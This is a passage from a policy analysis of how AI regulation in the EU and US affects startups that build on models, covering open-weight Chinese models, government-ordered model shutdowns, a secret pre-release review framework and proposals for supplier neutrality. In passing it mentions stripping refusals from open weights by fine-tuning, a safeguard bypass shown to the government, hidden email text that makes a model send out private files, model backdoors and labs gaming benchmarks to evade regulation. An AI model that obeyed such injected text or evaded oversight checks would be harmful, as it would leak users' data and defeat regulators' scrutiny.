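ACT also asked for relief, but it treated small companies mainly as makers of models. It objected that the draft expected safety evaluations to meet the standards of leading scientific journals, and that a small maker would have to negotiate any exception with the EU's AI Office. It proposed templates, checklists and fixed timelines. These would help a startup that trained an advanced model itself, but would do little for one that needs better information from a supplier.

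The code included duties to inform customers. Project DISCO, the blog of the technology association CCIA, complained that the draft was vague about the "additional information" makers should share with downstream providers. Buyers might agree, though they would probably want the list to be longer as well as clearer. SIIA, an association of nearly 400 companies in fields such as software, education and finance, supported model cards (short descriptions of a model) but warned that rigid requirements could expose trade secrets.

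By late 2025, DIGITAL SME had turned to a more immediate problem, the approaching deadline for its members' own high-risk duties. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), pointed out that only 15 of the 45 technical standards that companies needed were ready. He wanted enforcement against SMEs to wait until six months after the standards and other tools were in place. He also wrote that large model makers could bear burdens that SMEs could not. The alliance's joint letter *Help Europe Lead in AI* asked for a delay until at least August 2027.

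Neither text asks the EU to relax the duties on model makers. This is only weak evidence that the alliance still held its old position, because those duties had begun to apply in August 2025 and their start could no longer be postponed. The texts also do not repeat the demand for third-party assessment. The alliance's web page on AI still describes its past campaigning as a strategy to lower companies' compliance costs and to secure "strict regulation of AI foundation models".

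The argument for dividing duties fairly has lasted better than the demand for outside assessment. In March 2026 the German AI Association (2026), which represents more than 580 startups, SMEs and entrepreneurs, told EU lawmakers that larger companies must not use contracts to push compliance duties onto smaller providers that lack the control to fulfil them. It was complaining about large customers, whereas DIGITAL SME had complained about large suppliers. A startup that sells hiring software could face both problems at once if its model supplier disclaimed responsibility and a bank that bought the software demanded full compliance.

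The German association also wanted to delete the Act's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It argued that efficient training now gives smaller models comparable abilities, so the threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Regulators would instead rely on the broader criteria in Annex XIII, which include the numbers of business users and end users. In 2023, DIGITAL SME had wanted to use those two measures alongside compute.

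## The case for keeping open-weight models available

In July 2026, American startups worried about losing access to Chinese open-weight models, the strongest open models available, because officials in Washington were discussing measures that could cut them off. According to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese laboratories had released the leading open model, by size and ability, in nearly every month of 2026 up to August (Fortune, 2026). The startups wanted published models to stay available regardless of their country of origin, and the government to address particular dangers with narrower measures.

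### Two weeks in July

Cursor had built on an earlier model from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, at a substantially lower price. At first customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services, though the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions within three days.

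Officials and advisers drew opposite conclusions from K3. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, used it to argue against regulating American developers. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned against "bureaucratic controls" and criticised the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Others wanted to make Chinese models less attractive. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings among the options. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

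The newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their request for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide"; they also asked for strong American open models. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. One member, the founder Suhail Doshi, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under a ban. He gave no count, and the prediction is probably too strong, because a startup that lost Kimi could switch to an American or European open model or pay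 for a closed one. It would get worse results or face higher costs, and some startups with thin margins would presumably fail.

A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation". By then a much larger part of the industry had joined in.

### Who signed the open letter

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft also put on its website. Its signatories argued that open weights spread access to AI, strengthen competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

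James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, counted 25 signatories on the first day, all of them companies and none of which sold access to a closed frontier model. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 organisations three days later, and a later version of the letter on Microsoft's site lists 273.

About 60 of the 273 mainly sell finished applications or consumer services, including Notion, Replit, Zendesk, Workday and DoorDash. The number rises to roughly 100 with security vendors and makers of programming tools included, many of which also build on other companies' models. These categories are approximate, but application-layer companies are a minority on either count. Most of the others are chipmakers, cloud and hosting companies, suppliers of developer infrastructure, investors and model makers.

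Many of the companies on the list profit when models are cheap and plentiful. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) notes that more open models mean more customers for the Nvidia chips that run them. Models and chips are complements, in Stigler's terms, so Nvidia gains when models are cheap. This doesn't weaken the startups' own reasons, but the length of the list is a poor guide to how many startups depend on Chinese models.

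The model makers that signed include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, nor did any of the leading Chinese developers or Thinking Machines Lab, which Fortune names as one of the main American challengers in open models.

OpenAI was not on the first list of signatories but joined within three days. Its signature seems inconsistent with reports that it opposed open Chinese models. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hardest for curbs, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

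The most likely explanation is that the letter committed OpenAI to very little. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) notes that the signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. They also accepted legal measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so a company could agree with the whole letter and still want sanctions on Moonshot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also stopped short of publicly opposing a ban. He told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and said in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration. The Next Web does not quote anyone at OpenAI asking for a ban.

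### What the models cost

Suppose a startup's product handles 750 million input tokens and 250 million output tokens a month (a token is a word or part of one). Moonshot's product site lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Kimi, 2026). The input would cost $2,250 a month and the output $3,750, for a total of $6,000.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, gives average prices at the same ratio for two models on sale in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading closed model at the time, cost $4.81 per million tokens, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20. Doubleword, a hosting company, sells K3 for half what Moonshot charges to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for an answer.

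| Model and service | Bill for a billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | $4,810 |
| Kimi K3 from Moonshot, July 2026 | $6,000 |
| Kimi K3 from Moonshot, with 80% of the input cached | $4,380 |
| Kimi K3 from Doubleword, answers within 24 hours | $3,000 |

(Cached input is text that the model has already processed, such as instructions that the product repeats with every request.)

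K2.5 and GPT-5.2 offer the best like-for-like comparison because both scored 47 on the same index of model ability. Using K2.5, the open model, saves the startup $3,610 a month, or about $43,000 a year. That helps a seven-person company but is unlikely to decide whether it survives. A company that uses a hundred times as many tokens would save more than $4 million a year, and Doshi's warning is easier to believe for such a company.

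K3, however, costs five times as much per token as K2.5, and more than GPT-5.2 did six months earlier. It could still be a bargain, since its real competitors were newer, more expensive closed models, but the generalisation that Chinese open models are cheap is weaker than it was in January. The price per token can also understate what customers spend on K3, because it always reasons before it answers, which usually adds to the output they pay for.

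Running a model also costs money, even when its weights are free. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few startups could host it themselves. Competition among hosts should eventually lower the price, but one host, Doubleword, charges the same price as Moonshot for immediate answers.

Companies can save a lot by using an open model only where it is good enough. DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American supplier and send routine analysis to Chinese open models, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). If the startup in the example sent 90% of its tokens to K2.5 and the rest to GPT-5.2, it would pay $1,561, about a third of what it would pay for GPT-5.2 alone.

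Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put "some price pressure" on other suppliers. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies also choose Chinese models because their engineers can fine-tune them for a particular job. And a company can keep using a model it has downloaded, whereas a supplier's model can be withdrawn. That risk became less theoretical in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

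### Where the 80% figure came from

Supporters and opponents of restrictions both say that American startups depend heavily on Chinese models. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that "nearly 80% of U.S. startups" build applications on them, citing Luong's paper.

Luong made a weaker claim, reporting that a partner at a16z had given "a rough estimate" of 80% and citing an August 2025 article in The Economist. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* names the partner as Martin Casado and quotes him: "I’d say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." Interconnects says he was speaking about companies in his own venture portfolio, but it also uses the quotation to support the claim that most American startups begin with Chinese models.

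The figure began as a guess by one investor, Casado, about startups he saw, and he appears to have meant only those that had chosen an open model. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the startups used open models, 80% of that quarter would be only 20% of the total. The startups his firm invests in may also not resemble other startups, and he publicly advocates investment in open models.

Nobody seems to have a sound replacement for open-weight models. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track.

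### The case for restrictions

The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, and its developer can't block an abusive customer or quickly add a filter, as the developer of a closed model can. Developers typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without those filters and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The signatories of the open letter conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

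Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained on 27 July why this worries him most in biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. If attackers gain that much more than defenders, giving everyone the same model makes everyone less safe.

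A separate complaint concerns how Moonshot made K3. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot covertly distilled Fable on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and companies often do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Fox News reported that Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its models. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese developers get round American limits on chips because it needs much less computing power.

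Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had broken the chip limits. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes him as saying that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation.

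These allegations may be true, but Kratsios wrote only that "we have information" in his post, reproduced in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. The timing also limits what Fable can have contributed to K3, because Anthropic had released Fable only the month before. Moonshot could have used it late in training, or relied more on older Claude models.

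Dependence on China is the remaining worry. The House committee's chairmen compared open-weight models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay billions of dollars to replace it. Cotton fears backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers and an audit may miss. He was especially concerned about Cursor, because large defence contractors use it to write military software. Running a model on American servers keeps data out of China, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor. Bresnick adds the commercial danger that Beijing might stop letting foreigners have the newest models, leaving DoorDash or Airbnb with software that no longer improves.

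### How the companies reply

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would leave most of these dangers in place. Amodei made this point himself when he wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called harmless open models "a public good". Uko (2026) explains in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would also be hard to enforce because anyone can download the files. A ban would help most against backdoors and dependence, but a rule limited to defence contractors and critical infrastructure would address much of that danger without affecting most startups.

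The open letter's signatories answered the safety argument by saying that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one. This is a serious argument in cybersecurity, because the skill used to find a vulnerability in a program also helps its owner fix it. It doesn't apply to pandemics, which the letter never mentions. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wanted to settle the question for each model by testing it before release.

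An early test of K3 supported the startups' case. According to Axios, British and American government evaluators jointly reported on 23 July that K3 was significantly less capable in cyber than other frontier models. But they tested only one kind of danger in one model, and a successor could be much more capable.

The two sides are closer on distillation than the quarrel suggested. The signatories wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of broad restrictions on a common technique, and Amodei said he agreed. Kratsios also distinguished legitimate distillation from covert extraction. But a penalty aimed at Moonshot for extraction could still cut off startups' supply of models. If the government listed or sanctioned the company, hosts and customers might drop Kimi to be safe, whether or not the law restricted the files they already had.

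Amodei's alternative, compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, would exempt the weaker models that startups and academics make. It would still affect startups that build on the strongest open models, since a failed test could keep one of those models from being published. Amodei acknowledges that the testing would also need China's cooperation to work.

### What Washington had decided by December

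Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments in early 2024 on models whose weights anyone can download. Startups were among those who responded, including Hugging Face, which argued that openness helps smaller companies compete and lets outsiders examine models. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Its advice to monitor the risks has proved sound, but its conclusion about restrictions is a weak precedent for 2026 because the models it considered were far weaker than K3.

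The strongest measure under discussion in 2026 was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Axios wrote that listing Chinese AI laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. There is some reason to doubt this. Luong notes that the department listed Z.ai, another Chinese maker of open models, in January 2025, and that by October its models were among those that had overtaken Meta's in popularity on a public leaderboard.

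By mid-October the administration had not put any maker of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation and had no general policy on the practice, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November it acted on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips, which the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes as a way to stop Chinese AI companies from using them over the internet. The department then added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert chips but not stating that they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

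These measures leave startups free to use all models already published, but they may reduce the supply of new ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. A long delay would hurt companies that build on Moonshot's Kimi models, though less suddenly than a ban would.

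Officials were also considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a rule would presumably have made Cursor reveal the origin of Composer 2 at its launch. Disclosure would be useful to customers, though the officials' stated aim was to discourage use of Chinese models. The plan had not become a rule, and neither had the House committee's recommendations, which included building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

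In early December, an ordinary American startup could still build on Kimi K3. Government contractors had less freedom. The Defense Department already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek, and Cotton wanted to ban contractors across the government from using Chinese models. The startups had kept what they asked for in July, although their letters may not be the main reason. The people who described the disclosure plan to Reuters said it was meant to avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing, so the companies' opposition probably had some influence.

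### Licences that a maker must revoke

A state law can make an open model harder to build on without mentioning China or frontier risk. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, aims to help people recognise AI-generated content. In 2026 legislators proposed amending it through SB 1000, which included a clause requiring developers to revoke the licence of any user who failed to meet certain obligations.

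GitHub, which hosts software projects, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. Open-source licences are normally perpetual and irrevocable, and companies rely on that when they put somebody else's code or model into a product. A developer who must be able to revoke a licence can't offer a standard open-source one. The uncertainty would affect every user of the licence, including those who had done nothing wrong. A startup might have to ask its lawyers whether it could lose the right to use a model two years after building on it.

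The coalition proposed that developers should only have to tell users about good practice in the model's documentation, as an EU code on transparency allows. It added that the Californian law already applies directly to companies that modify and deploy a model. The coalition's argument is stronger than most objections to transparency rules because the coalition accepted the bill's purpose and objected to one mechanism. Revoking a licence would also achieve little against the worst offenders, since someone who deliberately strips the marks from AI-generated images would still have the weights and would probably carry on.

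## The case for early, equal and predictable access to new models

Companies that pay for API access have no downloaded copy of the model to fall back on. In June 2026 the American government got first Anthropic and then OpenAI to withhold their newest models from most customers. Many application-layer companies and investors objected. Some wanted new models sooner, some wanted everyone to get them at the same time, and others mainly wanted to know the rules.

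### The events of June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing such models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

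The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, although news reports often described the rule as 30 days before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed the government 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The order changed nothing at first for a company with a model already in its product, because it covered models still under development and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

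Ten days later the government took a much harsher step. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time. Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, had launched three days earlier.

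Anthropic's older models kept working, which limited the damage. A company that hadn't yet switched to Fable 5 lost only an improvement it was expecting. A company that had already moved its product to Fable 5 saw its requests fail until it switched to another model. In *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, the developer site devtake recommended going back to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready.

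The legal implications could have been worse than the outage. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised both model makers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A startup with foreign engineers or overseas customers would find such controls expensive and might have to keep the best model out of its product.

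The shutdown probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at the startup Corridor, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details.

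On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. A startup that built on OpenAI's models could keep using an older one, but it couldn't find out whether a competitor had the new one, because OpenAI didn't name the customers. On the same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline.

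Anthropic's customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. A week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The first GPT-5.6 customers had a head start of about 12 days.

### How application companies reacted

Aaron Levie runs Box, which stores companies' documents and sells AI tools for working with them. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he called the change one of the most important in AI in four years. He said that competing labs had been constantly "leapfrogging" each other and that this pressure had helped drive AI's rapid progress. Box and similar companies benefit from that race whichever lab is ahead.

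Levie's worry is more convincing about irregular delays than about regular ones. If customers got every new model exactly 30 days late, the gaps between releases would stay the same and the labs would still have reason to overtake each other. But in June the government stopped one lab's model after launch and held back another's before launch, so officials partly decided which lab was ahead.

Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that government involvement was "actually super important" and that officials needed to balance safety with broad access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." By the end of June, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI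 Policies* (2026).

Startups had worried about unequal access before the shutdown. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, Axios held a roundtable in New York where founders warned that startups would fall further behind if regulators gave big technology companies first access to frontier models. Dmitri Mirakyan, a co-founder of Creed, complained of attempts to use regulation to raise barriers to entry. Mehdi Jamei, who runs Veris AI, said, "Before the public [gets] access, we should be able to get access." Taken literally, that is a request for early access for startups like his, which isn't the same as equal access.

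The American Innovators Network sponsored the roundtable, and one of its advisers opened it by arguing that startups had been excluded from AI policymaking. Founders speaking at an event paid for by a lobby group are a poor sample of startup opinion, though they may well have been sincere.

### Speed, equal timing and published criteria

Companies that ask for better access to models may want new models to be released sooner or to reach all buyers on the same day. They may also want published criteria, so that they know in advance which models the government may hold back, for how long, and who may use them in the meantime.

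A government can make access early, equal or predictable without making it all three. The June shutdown treated Anthropic's customers equally, since none of them could use Fable 5, but it was sudden and followed no published rule. The GPT-5.6 preview gave 20 customers the model sooner than a general delay would have, but the others had to wait. A law that made everyone wait 90 days would be equal and predictable, but access would come later than in either of those cases.

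Equal timing matters most to a startup whose competitors all use the same supplier, and less when they use a different one. During the shutdown, a coding startup tied to Anthropic could fall behind one that used OpenAI, even if Anthropic treated all its own customers fairly. Companies that use open models also don't have to wait for federal reviewers, because the federal framework excludes those models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

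Published criteria are probably worth more to a company that plans its products months ahead than to one that can rebuild its product in a week. They also have the broadest support. In its statement, Anthropic endorsed a government power to block unsafe releases, provided it was part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Shipper and Pincus could presumably accept that too, though they might disagree with Anthropic about how often the government should use the power.

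### Better testing and a head start

A staged release can make a model safer while giving some companies an advantage over others. Suppose the government receives a finished model on day 0 and any company needs 21 days to add it to its product.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The government begins testing |
| 30 | Twenty chosen customers get the model |
| 45 | One of them finds that text hidden in an email can make the model send out private files, and the maker repairs the fault |
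| 51 | The chosen customers have finished products |
| 60 | Everyone else gets the model |
| 81 | The other companies have finished products |

The partner stage improves testing because customers use the model with data and software that a laboratory might not think to try. If the maker had skipped this stage, every company would have received the model on day 30 and had a product ready on day 51, but the model would still have had the fault. With the partner stage, the other companies get a safer model but finish their products 30 days after the chosen partners.

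The maker could forbid the chosen customers to sell anything built on the model before day 60. They would then launch that day, and their lead would shrink from 30 days to 21. It could shrink further if the maker published detailed documentation early, so that everyone could prepare. But the maker's own product teams would have had the model since at least day 0, and equal timing among outside buyers would not reduce the product teams' lead. A longer government review would help those teams by giving them more time to prepare while outside companies wait.

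Sometimes early access is meant to give defenders a head start. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers can use it, and giving everyone access at the same time would remove that protection. This is a strong argument for what the government did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. The executive order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Small organisations can therefore qualify for help as defenders of their own systems, but not as sellers of AI products.

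Outsiders can't tell whether the same argument justifies the GPT-5.6 preview, because they don't know who the 20 customers were or what they did with the model. Limiting early users to testing a model and defending their own systems with it would keep most of the security benefit and remove much of the commercial advantage.

### What is known about the federal framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House later previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source AI companies. In September more than 25 organisations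 from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes. The government's answer on 30 October is the best public evidence of how early access works. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an index of the records that officials refused to release. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

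Officials were still sending approvals two months after they had cleared GPT-5.6 for everyone, which suggests that the approvals were more than an emergency measure. The government says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The labs probably submitted those lists, and if so, a startup could become a partner only if its supplier nominated it. A lab has commercial reasons to nominate its biggest customers, so the government might approve a list that favours large companies without intending to.

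The order gives only broad purposes for early access, which are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. As is standard in executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a startup left off the list could not rely on it to challenge the decision. Partners may also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. A bank with a large legal department can meet these requirements more easily than a seven-person company.

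Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. He calls the arrangement de facto licensing. In an earlier analysis for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, he argued that no single step had created a licensing system but that the steps together amounted to one. The government had shown that it could take a model off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limited release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. The description fits how the largest labs behaved that month, but without the framework's text, outsiders cannot say what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

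Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that labs might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation, and classified tests make that harder. But officials could publish how long the partner stage can last, who qualifies as a partner and how to appeal without revealing any test questions. For the tests themselves, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes treating any trigger, public or classified, as a first screen. Reviewers would then consider evaluations of dangerous abilities, changes made after the main training, and how widely the maker plans to release the model.

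The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that officials had declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September. No public version seems to have appeared since, so companies that build on models still can't find out how to qualify for early access.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

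Model makers can also cut off a customer without any government request. In April 2025 Windsurf, a startup that sold an AI coding tool, had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. According to Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) in *AI Neutrality*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, news reports in early May said the two companies had reached a deal, and less than a month later Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off its access to Claude models. Users complained, and some moved to competitors.

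Anthropic said that it was reserving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, which may have been another motive. Windsurf had lost its supplier because of a planned takeover, which then collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest. Windsurf later offered Claude again, alongside more than 20 other models.

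In January 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by employees of xAI, the maker of Grok, who had access through Anthropic's customer Cursor. The same problem can arise with access to chips. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a model maker it had partnered with.

These cases show that suppliers sometimes use their control over access, but not how often. A complete cut-off is easy to notice, but a customer would find it much harder to prove that a supplier had slightly slowed its service or released a new version to its own product first.

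### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to require what they call AI neutrality. Their draft law would bar model makers from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or the availability of new versions. They took the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which imposed a similar duty on telephone companies. The rule would also cover products that the maker owns or has invested in, so OpenAI could not favour Harvey, a legal startup its fund has invested in, over Harvey's rivals.

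A maker could still charge more for faster service if it offered the same terms to similar customers. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, favour its affiliates when computing capacity ran short, or use confidential information from a customer's product to compete with that product. It would have to publish its prices, including discounts, and its policies on refusing or prioritising service.

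One objection is that competition already protects customers, because a supplier that treats them badly will lose them when a better model appears. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that give this some support. OpenAI's share of spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market can have a series of temporary monopolists. A leader could exploit its customers for a few months after each release, and in a fast-moving market a startup might not recover. That risk is plausible for startups selling coding tools, where users can leave quickly, but less so for those selling products with long contracts.

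Makers also have legitimate reasons to treat customers differently. They sometimes lack the computing capacity to serve everyone, and a court would struggle to distinguish honest rationing from an attack on a competitor. A maker may fear that a customer about to join a rival lab will help that rival copy its model by distillation. The draft makes exceptions for foreign adversaries, sanctioned organisations and security threats, but none specifically for American competitors.

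For the same reason, the law might not have protected Windsurf. Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off under their rule. Anthropic could have answered that a company about to belong to its main competitor was not "similarly situated" to its other customers, or that refusing to supply it was reasonable. A judge might have rejected both arguments, but probably not within the five days Windsurf had. The question has become more important since SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor, because Cursor's customers may want Claude or GPT models and Cursor's owner now competes with the labs that make them.

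The draft also covers far more companies than it needs to. It has no size threshold, and its definition of a foundation model would include almost any AI system that produces an output from an input. A startup that sold access to its own small model would have to publish every discount, just as Google would. A revenue threshold like the one a16z wants for safety laws would easily correct this. Congress could also leave the matter to the FTC, although Ramzanali and Rajan expect an FTC rule to be challenged in court. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

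A neutrality law could also conflict with staged releases. If OpenAI gave a new model to 20 customers at the government's request, the customers left out could complain of discrimination in the availability of new versions. The draft lets makers comply with laws and court orders, but a voluntary framework is neither. OpenAI would have to argue that the 20 customers were in a different position from everyone else or that the security exception applied. Either argument would be easier to make if the government published how it chose the 20 customers.

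## Do frontier rules burden companies that only build on models?

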